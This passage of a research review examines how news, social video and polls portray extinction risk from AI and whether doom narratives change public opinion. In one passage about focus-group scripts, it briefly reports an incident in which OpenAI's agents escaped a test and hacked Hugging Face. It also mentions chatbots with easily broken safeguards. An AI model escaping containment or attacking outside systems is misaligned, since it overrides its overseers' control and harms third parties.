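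The index measures style as well as fear. An invented headline such as "Will AI help you sleep better?" would score points for its question, pronoun, future tense and simple words. The features also don't measure a single thing very consistently. They scored 0.587 on omega, a measure of that consistency, and researchers usually want at least 0.7.

The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes João Magalhães and Rik Smit's study of AI coverage in the New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil from June 2020 to September 2023. That period includes ChatGPT's launch and the one-sentence statement on extinction. Journalists were fascinated by ChatGPT but also expressed a lot of doubt. Magalhães and Smit found that all three newspapers repeatedly presented AI's impact as unavoidable but its course as uncertain.

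They call this kind of coverage a "mediated technological drama", in which governments, companies, experts and citizens struggle over AI, the outcome is uncertain, and journalists take part as well as report. All three newspapers compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change, which raises the stakes. The idea helps explain how a newspaper can give space to both a chief executive's promises and a scientist's warnings, since both make AI seem momentous.

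Magalhães still faults journalists for treating AI as inevitable, which he argues served the interests of the big technology companies. He thinks they should have given more space to people who call for resistance. His study is weaker evidence on how often readers came across AI doom, because a theme can appear in all three newspapers and still be absent from most of their articles.

Lee and Park's *Framing Generative AI* (2026), published in *Journalism & Mass Communication Quarterly*, found more everyday concerns in New York Times and Wall Street Journal coverage of generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. The articles most often discussed effects on society and the economy. They attributed responsibility for ethical problems, and for solving them, to society more often than to individuals.

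Researchers disagree about the tone of AI news coverage since ChatGPT's release. According to Vicsek and colleagues, some studies found more emphasis on risks than before, while another found that positive coverage still dominated. Many of these studies analyzed only headlines or parts of articles because the number of articles had grown so quickly.

### How often the news mentions extinction

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) give the most direct count of news articles reporting AI harms in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. They started with more than 1.2 million links to English-language articles published between January 2022 and October 2024. They kept those from national news outlets that had a political bias rating and downloaded 42,853 articles from 27 countries. Many of the others were behind paywalls or no longer online. They then used GPT-4o to identify 16,312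 articles that reported a negative impact of AI and to sort the impacts into categories.

| Category | Examples | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Job losses, deception, election interference | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights | Privacy, discrimination, copyright | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Over-reliance on AI, harm to mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Child abuse images, violent content | 8.3% |
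| Existential | Extinction, loss of control, misaligned AI | 7.2% |
| Environmental | Energy and water use, mining | 1.9% |

Existential risk came fifth of the six categories. An article could fall into several categories, and the percentages exclude articles that reported no harm. Existential risk appeared in under 3% of all 42,853 articles. That was almost four times as often as environmental harm, although data centres later became a major political issue in the United States.

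The ranking covers only six of the study's 12 categories. Allaham and colleagues dropped the other six because GPT-4o missed too many cases in them. Two of the researchers coded a sample of 1,060 impacts and agreed almost perfectly (alpha = 0.97), but GPT-4o put about 15% of the same sample into plainly wrong categories. The 7.2% is therefore rough, but even if the true share were twice as high, existential risk would come far behind societal and legal harms.

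Small differences between outlets are less reliable. Existential risk appeared in 9.1% of articles from right-leaning outlets and 6.8% from left-leaning ones. It was most common in Europe and the Middle East, at 9%, and least common in Africa. Classification errors or the choice of outlets could explain gaps this small.

North America did not have the highest share, even though its AI news has a reputation for negativity. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) compares regions and finds that North American news emphasises caution more strongly than innovation or collaboration. This pattern is closely associated with the region's general tendency towards negative news, so some of the negativity may have little to do with AI itself. Cautious coverage also doesn't necessarily include much about extinction, since an article about biased hiring software is cautionary too.

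*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), by the same three researchers, sorted a similar collection of articles into different categories. It used 12,385 articles that reported harms, from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. Its links came from the same source and period as those in the 27-country study, so the two studies don't independently confirm each other. GPT-4o scored 0.90 with the new categories, compared with 0.60 in the 27-country study, on a measure that combines precision and recall and on which 1 is perfect.

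But the new scheme had no separate category for existential risk. It put extinction under "AI system safety, failures and limitations", together with problems such as chatbots whose safeguards are easy to break. That category appeared in 20% of the American articles. Much of the gap between this 20% and the 7.2% comes from how the researchers drew their categories, so neither figure alone shows whether the press is obsessed with dangerous AI.

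In this category, left-leaning American outlets tended to write about systems that were unreliable or not capable enough, while right-leaning outlets concentrated on dangerous capabilities that could cause mass harm or extinction. This observation comes from reading examples, so it shows a difference in emphasis but not how large it is.

Left- and right-leaning outlets differed more clearly on other subjects. Misuse of AI appeared in 43% of articles from right-leaning outlets, which warned that the government would make AI "woke", and in 36% of articles from left-leaning outlets, which warned about far-right propaganda. Economic and environmental harms appeared in 26% of articles on the right and 37% on the left. Only about 460 of the articles came from right-leaning outlets, so a few websites that published many of them could have influenced the results.

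### What people see on TikTok and YouTube

Many people come across AI in short videos more often than in newspapers. For *Memes > Doom*, the newsletter Free Systems searched for keywords related to positive or negative feelings about AI and collected roughly 25,000 TikTok and YouTube videos from 2026, with more than two billion views. Software transcribed the videos, and two language models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, classified each one by topic and by whether it embraced or resisted AI. The team used hand-checked samples to decide how strict the models should be.

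Content that embraced AI outweighed content that resisted it by about 3 to 1 when each topic was weighted by reach. Under this weighting, a video with a million views counted a thousand times as much as one with a thousand views.

| Embracing AI | Share | Resisting AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI memes and effects | 43% | Theft of artists' work | 22% |
| Careers and productivity | 25% | Deepfakes and misinformation | 19% |
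| Creative tools | 15% | Job losses | 13% |
| Education | 8% | General dislike of AI | 13% |
| AI companions | 4% | Existential risk | 8% |
| Scientific breakthroughs | 1% | Energy and data centres | 6% |

Existential risk made up 8% of content that resisted AI. If the 3-to-1 ratio also holds for views, that is about 2% of all content that took a side. Many of the most popular videos in this category were clips of Geoffrey Hinton and other famous figures, or summaries of their views. Fear of extinction on these platforms seems to have come largely from experts.

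The category is fairly loose. One example is a video about an Anthropic model getting into the wrong hands, which is about misuse, and another calls AI demonic. The keywords may have influenced the 3-to-1 ratio, because a list with more of enthusiasts' phrases would find more enthusiasts. A sober half-hour explanation of AI risk might contain none of the keywords. The analysis also doesn't separate ordinary videos from those that donors or companies paid for.

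A commenter on the post raised a more basic objection, that Free Systems had classified what creators were doing, not how audiences reacted. A video with two million views would count as embracing AI even if its comment section was full of complaints about "AI slop". Platforms show people AI videos they didn't ask for, and some people watch things they hate. Since AI makes videos cheap to produce, the ratio may reflect what is profitable to make more than what the public thinks.

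Another reader doubted that AI memes should count as positive, because someone can enjoy using AI to make a video of dancing pandas and still think AI is dangerous. Memes and effects make up 43% of the content classed as embracing AI, and without them its lead over negative content falls from 3:1 to about 1.7:1. Partly for this reason, the analysts preferred "adopters" and "resisters" to "positive" and "negative".

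The objections weaken the claim that most people like AI. They weaken the finding that existential risk was a small topic less, because that finding depends on what the videos were about. *Memes > Doom* was already online in July 2026, so it can't show how much coverage of existential risk changed after Coxon's thread.

### Why studies find hype, caution and panic

Critics have accused journalists of both overselling AI and scaring people about it. *AI Hype in Journalism* (Dodds, Mine and colleagues, 2026) traces hype to journalistic norms, the software that distributes digital media, and the technology elite's promises. Vicsek and colleagues found less hype than they had been led to expect, as did Magalhães and Smit, but these accounts conflict less than they seem to.

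Timing is part of the explanation. In the three American dailies, the number of articles about AI peaked in 2019, dipped, and then rose sharply in 2023. Vicsek and colleagues studied a year during the dip, when AI had failed to fulfill some earlier promises. Coverage in the same newspapers might have been very different eighteen months later.

Studies also use "hype", "caution" and "panic" to mean different things. Vicsek and colleagues use "hype" for extravagant optimism combined with rising coverage. They also mention "doomsday hype", which refers to predictions that AI will become enormously powerful and then cause a catastrophe. An article saying that AI will soon outthink everyone and might kill them could therefore count as hype because it exaggerates AI's power, as caution because it stresses a harm, or as panic because it frightens people.

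The share of AI articles that mention extinction can also fall while their number rises. Suppose a newspaper publishes 20 articles about AI in one month, and two mention extinction. A year later it publishes 100 in a month, and five do. A researcher could fairly report that the coverage had become calmer, because the share fell from 10% to 5%, but a regular reader could just as fairly say it had become more alarming, because the number of articles mentioning extinction more than doubled. Most counts also give the same weight to a front-page story as to a short item that few people read.

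No content analysis of the coverage since September 2026 has turned up so far. Such studies can take years to appear. The one by Vicsek and colleagues came out three and a half years after the last article in its sample. For now, the evidence is mostly journalists' own impressions. Linehan (2026) complains in the Irish Times article *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?* that the coverage leaves people "uncomfortably short on answers", which criticizes its quality but doesn't measure its volume.

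Researchers who count the September coverage will have to separate warnings from rebuttals. The L.A. Times column mentions extinction repeatedly, so a simple keyword search would count it as another story about AI doom, but it argues that AI won't wipe out humanity and that people should worry about the humans in charge of it. It quotes Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, who says that predictions of extinction are better understood as prophecies than as forecasts.

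## Do people change their minds after reading or watching a doom narrative?

The best way to find out whether a message changes people's minds is to choose at random who sees it and then question everyone. Large random groups start out nearly alike in age, politics and everything else, so any later difference too big to be chance must come from the message.

Few researchers have tested whether AI doom narratives change people's minds. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI. Only about one in eight used a survey experiment, and hardly any dealt with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most mental work. The main randomised experiments have used headlines, short articles or single sentences, which are easy to test, but people mostly share other things, such as memes and half-hour videos.

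### Five headlines about catastrophe

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and nobody could participate twice. The researchers balanced the samples for gender and political ideology, but people who sign up for paid surveys may still differ from the public in other ways.

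Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about AI's immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and the control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the tone would be the same across groups.

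Participants then rated the dangers and benefits of AI. In the first experiment, they said how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each one. Hoes and Gilardi came to think that this question mixed up what AI could do with what it will do, since someone can believe that AI could kill everyone but almost certainly won't. So in the later experiments they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened.

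People who had read the extinction headlines rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe than people who had read nothing did. The difference was 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June, about what you would see if a quarter of the readers moved up one point and the rest didn't move. On a ten-point version of the question in June, the difference was 0.31 points, which could have been due to chance.

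Hoes and Gilardi had to guard against chance findings because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Researchers usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. By that standard, three or four of the 69 results would count as significant even if none of the effects existed. They therefore also calculated adjusted p-values, which set a stricter standard for each result when there are many of them.

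Whatever they had read, participants thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. But they rated the impact of the two about the same, which is surprising because an existential harm could mean the end of humanity. Perhaps people found it hard to set aside their disbelief and imagine that it had happened, or perhaps they rated job losses and bias so close to the top of the scale that they had little room to rate extinction higher.

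The article reports no follow-up, so it is unknown whether the effect lasted until the next day.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Hoes and Gilardi designed their experiments to test the common charge that AI doom narratives draw attention away from harm AI is already doing. *Nature* made the charge in a 2023 editorial, saying that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Blake Richards and three co-authors gave a reason for the charge in the magazine *Noema*, arguing that people and institutions have limited attention. *Big bang, low bar* quotes the *Nature* editorial to dispute it.

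If individual readers respond that way, people who have just read about extinction should care less about bias or misinformation than people who have read nothing. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed ratings of immediate harms, compared with the control group. An adjusted p-value below 0.05 counts as significant.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
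|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they happened | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
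| Impact if they happened | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven changes are increases, including the only one that clearly passes the test. If anything, reading about one danger from AI seems to make people slightly more worried about the others.

The exception is the drop of 0.42 points in May. Its p-value of 0.051 narrowly misses significance, but that alone is no reason to ignore it. A better reason for doubt is that the larger June experiment didn't find the drop again. The June figures imply that the true change was probably between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4, so any distraction among those participants was slight. However, the June participants were all American and half of the May sample was British, and nobody has checked whether British readers react differently.

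Commentators have drawn weaker and stronger conclusions from this. In the University of Zurich's press release about the study, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" taking place at the expense of present problems. The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* says the charge of distraction "simply is not true".

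The post goes too far, because people can rate every risk as worrying on a survey scale, while institutions have to choose. A parliamentary committee with time for one hearing must pick between extinction and biased hiring software, and a foundation can't spend the same money on two projects. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) is about right to treat the experiments as evidence against distraction in individual readers, and the effect on political agendas, funding and regulators as an open question. Grant records and lists of committee hearings would be better evidence of that effect than another survey.

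*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reconstructs the institutional version of the charge, in which talk of extinction increases hype and investment and makes technology executives more prominent, and these effects crowd out work on present harms. Each step needs its own evidence, and ChatGPT is again a simpler explanation for the investment. Even if the talk did bring in money, more investment could also bring more scrutiny of what AI does. The paper grants that executives who resist regulation while promising to regulate themselves could distract from present harms.

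### Longer articles and shorter warnings

Longer texts can change people's views more than five headlines can. In May 2024, researchers in the United States randomly assigned some participants in a national survey to read a mock news article of just over 400 words. Of these, 829 read a version about the benefits of AI and 877 read one about its risks. Both versions covered the same subjects, such as jobs, health care and education. Another 1,330 people read only a one-sentence definition of AI.

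On seven-point scales, the article about risks lowered people's expectations of what AI would do to daily life by 0.80 points compared with the definition alone. It also raised support for federal regulation by 0.21 points and slightly lowered trust in science in general. The article about benefits raised expectations by 0.40 points and didn't change views on regulation.

These effects are larger than the ones Hoes and Gilardi found, but the article groups weren't quite comparable to the control group. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on the article, a rule that couldn't apply to the control group because it had no article to read. The article groups may therefore have contained more patient readers, which could explain some of their difference from the control group. Comparing the two article groups with each other avoids this problem because the rule applied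 to both. They ended up 1.2 points apart, so the framing effect looks real, though it's uncertain exactly how much of it came from fear and how much from reassurance.

The experiment is still only indirect evidence about AI doom, because the frightening article did not mention extinction. It warned about errors, surveillance, unfeeling robots and pupils who never learn to write. The experiment does show that a single article can shift opinion of AI.

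A bare mention of extinction had much less effect. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* tested a one-sentence "Pandora's box" text, which said among other things that AI "could spell the end of humanity". On a scale from 0 to 4, average support for AI was 2.41 among people who read it and 2.50 among people who read no such sentence, a difference that could be due to chance. Support averaged 2.59 among people who read that AI could solve many of the world's problems, and only the difference between the hopeful and frightening sentences was statistically significant. Even the most extreme combinations of text and picture were only about half a point apart.

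That experiment grew partly out of an earlier one that found almost nothing. In *From Skynet to Siri*, Obozintsev (2018) edited a New York Times article about software that reads people's emotions to make four versions. They presented the software as social progress, as a Pandora's box, as both or as neither. Each of 176 students at an American university read one randomly assigned version.

The versions made no measurable difference to how worried the students were, how safe they thought AI was or whether they expected it to control people. The only effect was that the progress and danger passages together made students more hopeful and enthusiastic. That may be a fluke, because Obozintsev tested about a dozen outcomes for three possible effects each, and one or two of that many tests will usually look significant by luck. The groups, of about 44 students each, were also too small to detect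 a modest effect.

The danger passages were about privacy, such as an insurer raising its fees when a customer shows signs of depression. But when Obozintsev asked the students what came to mind when they heard about AI, most described a threat to humanity, whichever version they had read. One wrote, "How they may take over the world someday". This was more than four years before ChatGPT, and the students evidently knew the story already. An experiment can't measure how a story first affected people if they knew it before the experiment began.

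### Asking the same people twice

Other studies report larger changes but have weaker designs. In a pre-post design, researchers ask people a question, show them a message and ask them again, often without a comparison group that sees no message.

If a stranger asks you how likely AI is to wipe out humanity, plays you a video in which Elon Musk says that it might, and then asks you again, you can guess which answer the stranger hopes for. You might raise your estimate a little out of politeness, which psychologists call a demand effect. You might also change your answer because you have thought about the question for ten minutes. A comparison group that watched something else between the two questions would show how much the extra thinking matters. It wouldn't remove the demand effect, because only the people who saw the warning could guess what the stranger wanted.

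Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary* describes a study of 500 American and Dutch adults. The organisation campaigns to raise public awareness of extinction risks. It ran ten surveys of 50 people each, with one news item per survey, such as a Vox article or a CNN video about Stephen Hawking's warnings. Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction within a century, both before and after seeing the item. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

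The 6.8% increase in the summary is in percentage points, so the average estimate rose by half from its starting value of 13.5%. A relative increase of 6.8% would have raised it only to 14.4%.

Participants also listed events they thought could cause human extinction, and more than 90% didn't mention AI at first. The researchers counted someone as more aware if AI appeared on the list afterwards or moved up it. By this measure, an average of 40% became more aware. But the measure doesn't capture decreases, because the researchers grouped people who ranked AI lower afterwards with people who hadn't changed. If 20 of 50 people had reshuffled their lists at random, about ten would have moved AI up, and the researchers would have reported that 20% had become more aware. The average probability doesn't have this flaw, because decreases offset increases.

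Videos raised the estimates by 4.8 points more than articles did. This comparison is more trustworthy than the overall rise, because demand effects should have influenced both groups. But the difference could be due to the fame of the speakers rather than the medium. The videos featured Musk and Hawking, while some of the articles came from a Dutch newspaper.

The researchers didn't measure how long the effect lasted. They cite earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted. If that held here, a rise of just over three points would remain.

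Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, ran a smaller pilot study for a course. 100 Americans each spent about three minutes reading one of four texts about catastrophic risk, and 79% said it had made them more concerned. About the same share said they had become more supportive of federal regulation.

Wilson asked people after they had read a text how it had affected their concern, which encourages them to say that it had. He didn't ask how worried they were beforehand. Twenty of the 100 participants were his friends and family, who knew what he hoped to find. He assigned the four texts at random, so he could fairly compare them with one another. A story about gradually losing control scored highest, but the differences were small enough to be chance.

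He also misread his effect size of 0.228, taking it to mean that the reading had a moderate impact on people's concern. The figure measures how much the four texts differed in their effect. It would have been zero if all four had raised concern by the same large amount.

The most detailed before-and-after results come from the Harvard event on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in March 2026. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that about 180 people attended. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then spent 35 minutes questioning him and raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions at the end. Attendees answered an anonymous survey on their phones before and after the event, and the two sets of responses could be matched for 89 people.

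The survey asked for the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%, but 61% of the 89 people gave the same answer both times. A third raised their estimate and 7% lowered it.

The median jumped because of how the survey recorded the answers. People chose from seven ranges, and the paper counts each range as its midpoint, so 40–60% becomes 50% and 60–80% becomes 70%. The median is the middle answer, the 45th of 89. If that answer moves from the lower of these two ranges to the higher, the median rises 20 points, even if few other answers changed. The mean, which takes every answer into account, rose about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, which is close to the change in the American and Dutch surveys.

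| How much people said they had known before | People | Raised their estimate | Kept it | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers changed their views most, which makes sense because people who already know the arguments learn little from hearing them again. But the survey asked about prior knowledge only after the event. People shaken by the talk might well have decided that they hadn't known much beforehand, which would create the same pattern. The fall among experts comes from two people.

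The self-selected audience may have been unusually open to the argument. It may equally have shifted less than another audience would, since nearly everyone already agreed that the risk of extinction should be a global priority. Forty people completed the first survey but had no matching second one. If some of them left early because they were unimpressed, the paper overstates the event's effect.

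Soares and Kestin both took part in the event and wrote the paper together, so Soares was measuring how persuasive his own talk about his own book was. This gives readers a reason to check which figures the paper puts first, though it doesn't make the figures wrong. The abstract gives the median of 70% but leaves out the six-point rise in the mean. The paper openly discusses self-selection and the pressure to agree.

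### Which warning would make people act?

Campaigners usually want people to act, for example by writing to a senator, and convincing people that the danger is greater doesn't guarantee that they will. They choose between campaign themes using message tests, which compare how audiences react to different wordings.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 short messages about AI on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, mental health, inequality and existential risk. Two of the researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to demand regulation of AI.

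The researchers used a method called maximum difference scaling. Each participant answered 15 questions, and each question showed four messages picked at random. The participant chose the message that would most motivate them to act, for example by signing a petition, and the one that would least motivate them. A message scores well if people pick it as the most motivating more often than as the least. For example, if a message appears 100 times and people pick it as the most motivating 20 times and the least motivating 35 times, its score is 20 − 35, or −15. If every message provoked the same reaction, they would all score about zero.

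Of the six themes, jobs did best overall and children did nearly as well. Existential risk came last overall, and was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups. It came fourth among people aged 18 to 24, although according to the abstract it was the lowest in every group.

Forcing people to choose is useful because many would call every message important on an ordinary scale. But it produces only a ranking, and a message that ranks last might still motivate people. The test had no control group, so it can't show whether the extinction messages motivated people weakly, had no effect or put them off. Participants were also predicting their own behaviour, and nobody counted how many signed anything. With only three messages per theme, one bad sentence can lower a whole theme's average, as a line about AI as "a good therapist" did for mental health.

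The extinction result is therefore good evidence of what people prioritize, but weak evidence of whether doom narratives persuade them. It fits Hoes and Gilardi's finding that people think AI is more likely to cause immediate harms.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) suggests that the right example can make catastrophe more convincing. Engagious held focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants show how they feel about each passage by turning a dial as they listen.

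In the first round, in late July 2026, the script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives didn't. For the second round, in August, Engagious replaced the three men's warnings with an account of how OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. According to Engagious, future dangers that had sounded like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible.

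The incident probably helped, but it wasn't the only change between the rounds. The new script also included an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, and a weak argument that AI makes people stupid was replaced with a stronger one that AI is dehumanising. Engagious doesn't report scores or the number of participants, so outsiders can't judge how big the improvement was. A proper test would have randomly assigned half of each group to the old script and half to the new one, in the same week.

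### How a warning can worry people without moving them

Headlines about extinction make people rate AI as more dangerous, but people say extinction is one of the subjects least likely to make them act. Both can be true, because a warning that worries more people may lead fewer to act. Suppose 40 of 100 people who see a warning about extinction become more worried, and two write to a politician. Of another 100 who see a warning about children and chatbots, 25 become more worried and five write. A campaign's choice of warning would then depend on whether it measured worry or counted letters.

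Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why the threat of extinction might fail to mobilise people. People avoid reminders of their own death. They underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario in which AI rapidly improves itself, such as *AI 2027*, feels unrealistic. And they engage more with things they can relate to their own lives, which is hard with an AI takeover because nobody has lived through one. The message test measured preferences and didn't test these explanations.

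Its results fit the lack of personal experience better than a recoil from death. If people simply recoiled from death, messages about weapons of mass destruction should have done as badly as messages about extinction, but they did better. The children theme also brought death to mind, as focus group participants repeatedly mentioned Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers who killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. But that theme is closer to personal experience, since a parent can easily picture a lonely child talking to a chatbot at night.

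It also fits what happened in Engagious's second round, where a real event had more effect than three famous names. Trippenbach and colleagues make a similar point about *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that is often credited with changing public opinion. Its viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War. Until the summer of 2026, people warning about rogue AI had few comparable events to point to. The message test took place nine months before the attack on Hugging Face, so the extinction message might do better if someone repeated the test now.

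Another explanation is that people don't know what to do about extinction. In *A Meta-Analysis of Fear Appeals* (2000), Kim Witte and Mike Allen combined the results of many experiments on frightening health messages. Strong fear changed behaviour most when the message also convinced people that they could do something effective about the danger. When it didn't, people tended to defend themselves against the fear, for instance by denying the problem. A smoker can respond to a warning by quitting, but journalists complained that Jacob Coxon's thread gave its readers nothing similar to do. Nobody seems to have tested whether these findings apply to AI. A simple test would be to add a concrete request to half of the copies of an extinction message and count who follows it.

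People may support rules on AI without being frightened into it. In the first round of focus groups, before the script included the Hugging Face story, Engagious found that participants backed all six policies it described, whether or not they worried about a catastrophe. The policies included a duty to report incidents and a switch to turn off AI in a crisis.

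## Has public fear of extinction from AI grown, and do people act on it?

Experiments show how a warning affects the people who read it, but pollsters can tell whether a whole country has become more afraid only by asking the same question for years. Few have done so, and Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* notes that most surveys about AI cover only one point in time.

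The longest series of polls about extinction from AI comes from YouGov, which surveys an online panel. It asks Americans how concerned they are "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". YouGov (2023) first asked a very large sample this question in April 2023, when 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, and repeated it that November. *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* (Nanji) reports the result for late 2024, and YouGov (2025) gives two more from 2025.

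| When YouGov asked | People surveyed | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| 27 November to 3 December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| March 2025 | – | 37% |
| 27 to 30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% |

The ten-point fall between April 2023 and the end of 2024 is too large to be chance. The six-point rise in 2025 is less certain. It only just exceeds the margin of error on the difference, which is about 5.7 points if the March poll was about as large as the June one.

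By mid-2025, Americans were no more afraid of extinction from AI than they had been in 2023, despite two years of memes, warnings and news coverage. They may have been unusually nervous at the time of the first poll, because OpenAI had released GPT-4 three weeks earlier and more than 1,000 technology leaders had just called for a pause in AI development.

### Liberals became more afraid

The 43% from June 2025 is the latest available figure for all adults. It predates Jacob Coxon's thread of 8 September 2026, so it can't show how people reacted. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, from September 2026, reports that concern about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%. It is unclear whether YouGov interviewed these people before or after the thread.

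Other evidence suggests that much of the liberal shift came earlier. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey about AI's growing role in daily life. Overall, 52% of adults were more concerned than excited, the same as in 2023. But concern rose from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans.

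Concern about AI in daily life rose among Pew's liberal Democrats by almost the same amount as fear of extinction rose among YouGov's liberals, and Pew had finished its interviews three months before Coxon posted. The rise in liberals' fear of extinction may therefore be part of a wider turn against AI. The two trends differ among conservatives, who became less concerned about AI in daily life but no less afraid of extinction.

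In early 2026 YouGov also asked whether people were concerned that "a technology", without naming AI, would end the human race. 41% were, including 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans, so a party gap of this kind existed months before the thread. People who fear that AI will end humanity should also fear that a technology will, so the result is little evidence that fear of AI had risen sharply by then.

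### How the wording changes the number

In 2025 polls, 16%, 43% or 53% of Americans saw AI as a threat to humanity's existence, depending on the question. In June, YouGov found that 43% were concerned about this threat. In August, YouGov (2025) asked people to pick up to three possible causes of extinction from a list, and only 16% picked robots or AI. More than half of Democrats picked nuclear war and more than half picked climate change, and anyone who picked both of those and a pandemic could not also pick AI.

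The 53% comes from the October poll in which YouGov asked 1,770 adults how likely AI was to destroy humanity. Android Central (2025) reports that 61% of the same people thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. The two figures total 114%, so at least 14% of respondents must have called both outcomes likely. The two answers are compatible, since a machine could destroy humanity without being smarter than people, but the overlap suggests that some respondents use "somewhat likely" to mean little more than "possible".

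People can also think something likely without being concerned about it. In a second poll in April 2023, YouGov asked both questions about nine possible causes of extinction. 62% thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 42% were concerned, perhaps because some believers see nothing to fear in it. For AI the figures were close, at 44% and 46%. The gap between the June and October 2025 polls was ten points, though the four months between them may explain part of it.

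YouGov ran the second poll partly because people had criticised the first one, which asked about extinction only after mentioning AI overtaking human intelligence and its "profound risks to society". The new version first asked about the end of humanity in general, then listed AI among nine threats and let people say that extinction by AI was impossible, which 10% did. The share concerned about AI was again 46%. AI ranked fifth, behind nuclear weapons and world war (66% each), a pandemic (53%) and climate change (52%).

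Before naming any cause, YouGov asked people how concerned they were about the end of the human race, and only 43% said they were concerned. More people were concerned about some specific causes, even though anyone who fears extinction by nuclear war also fears extinction. YouGov attributes this to the conjunction fallacy, the mistake that Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters made. A poll that names AI probably finds more fear than people would have expressed unprompted.

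### The polls after Coxon's thread

Several pollsters asked about AI in the five weeks after the thread, each in a different way.

| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Sample | What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September | 2,064 adults | There is at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% |
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | They worry that AI will act on its own to harm people | Most |
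| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September | Adults nationwide | They are concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos | 9–13 October | 2,545 adults | There is a high risk of human extinction | 33% |

The Politico figure led to headlines saying that most Americans think AI could wipe out humanity. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Those who saw a moderate risk may well expect humanity to survive, and without them the total is 37%.

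Public First asked the same question in Britain, Germany, Spain, Canada and France. In each of the six countries, including the US, between 55% and 65% of respondents saw at least a moderate risk, according to IRTAFAX's Ukrainian report *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* ("People want to slow AI development", 2026). An average of 12% chose the most extreme answer, "almost certainly", so Americans were somewhat more likely than others to choose it.

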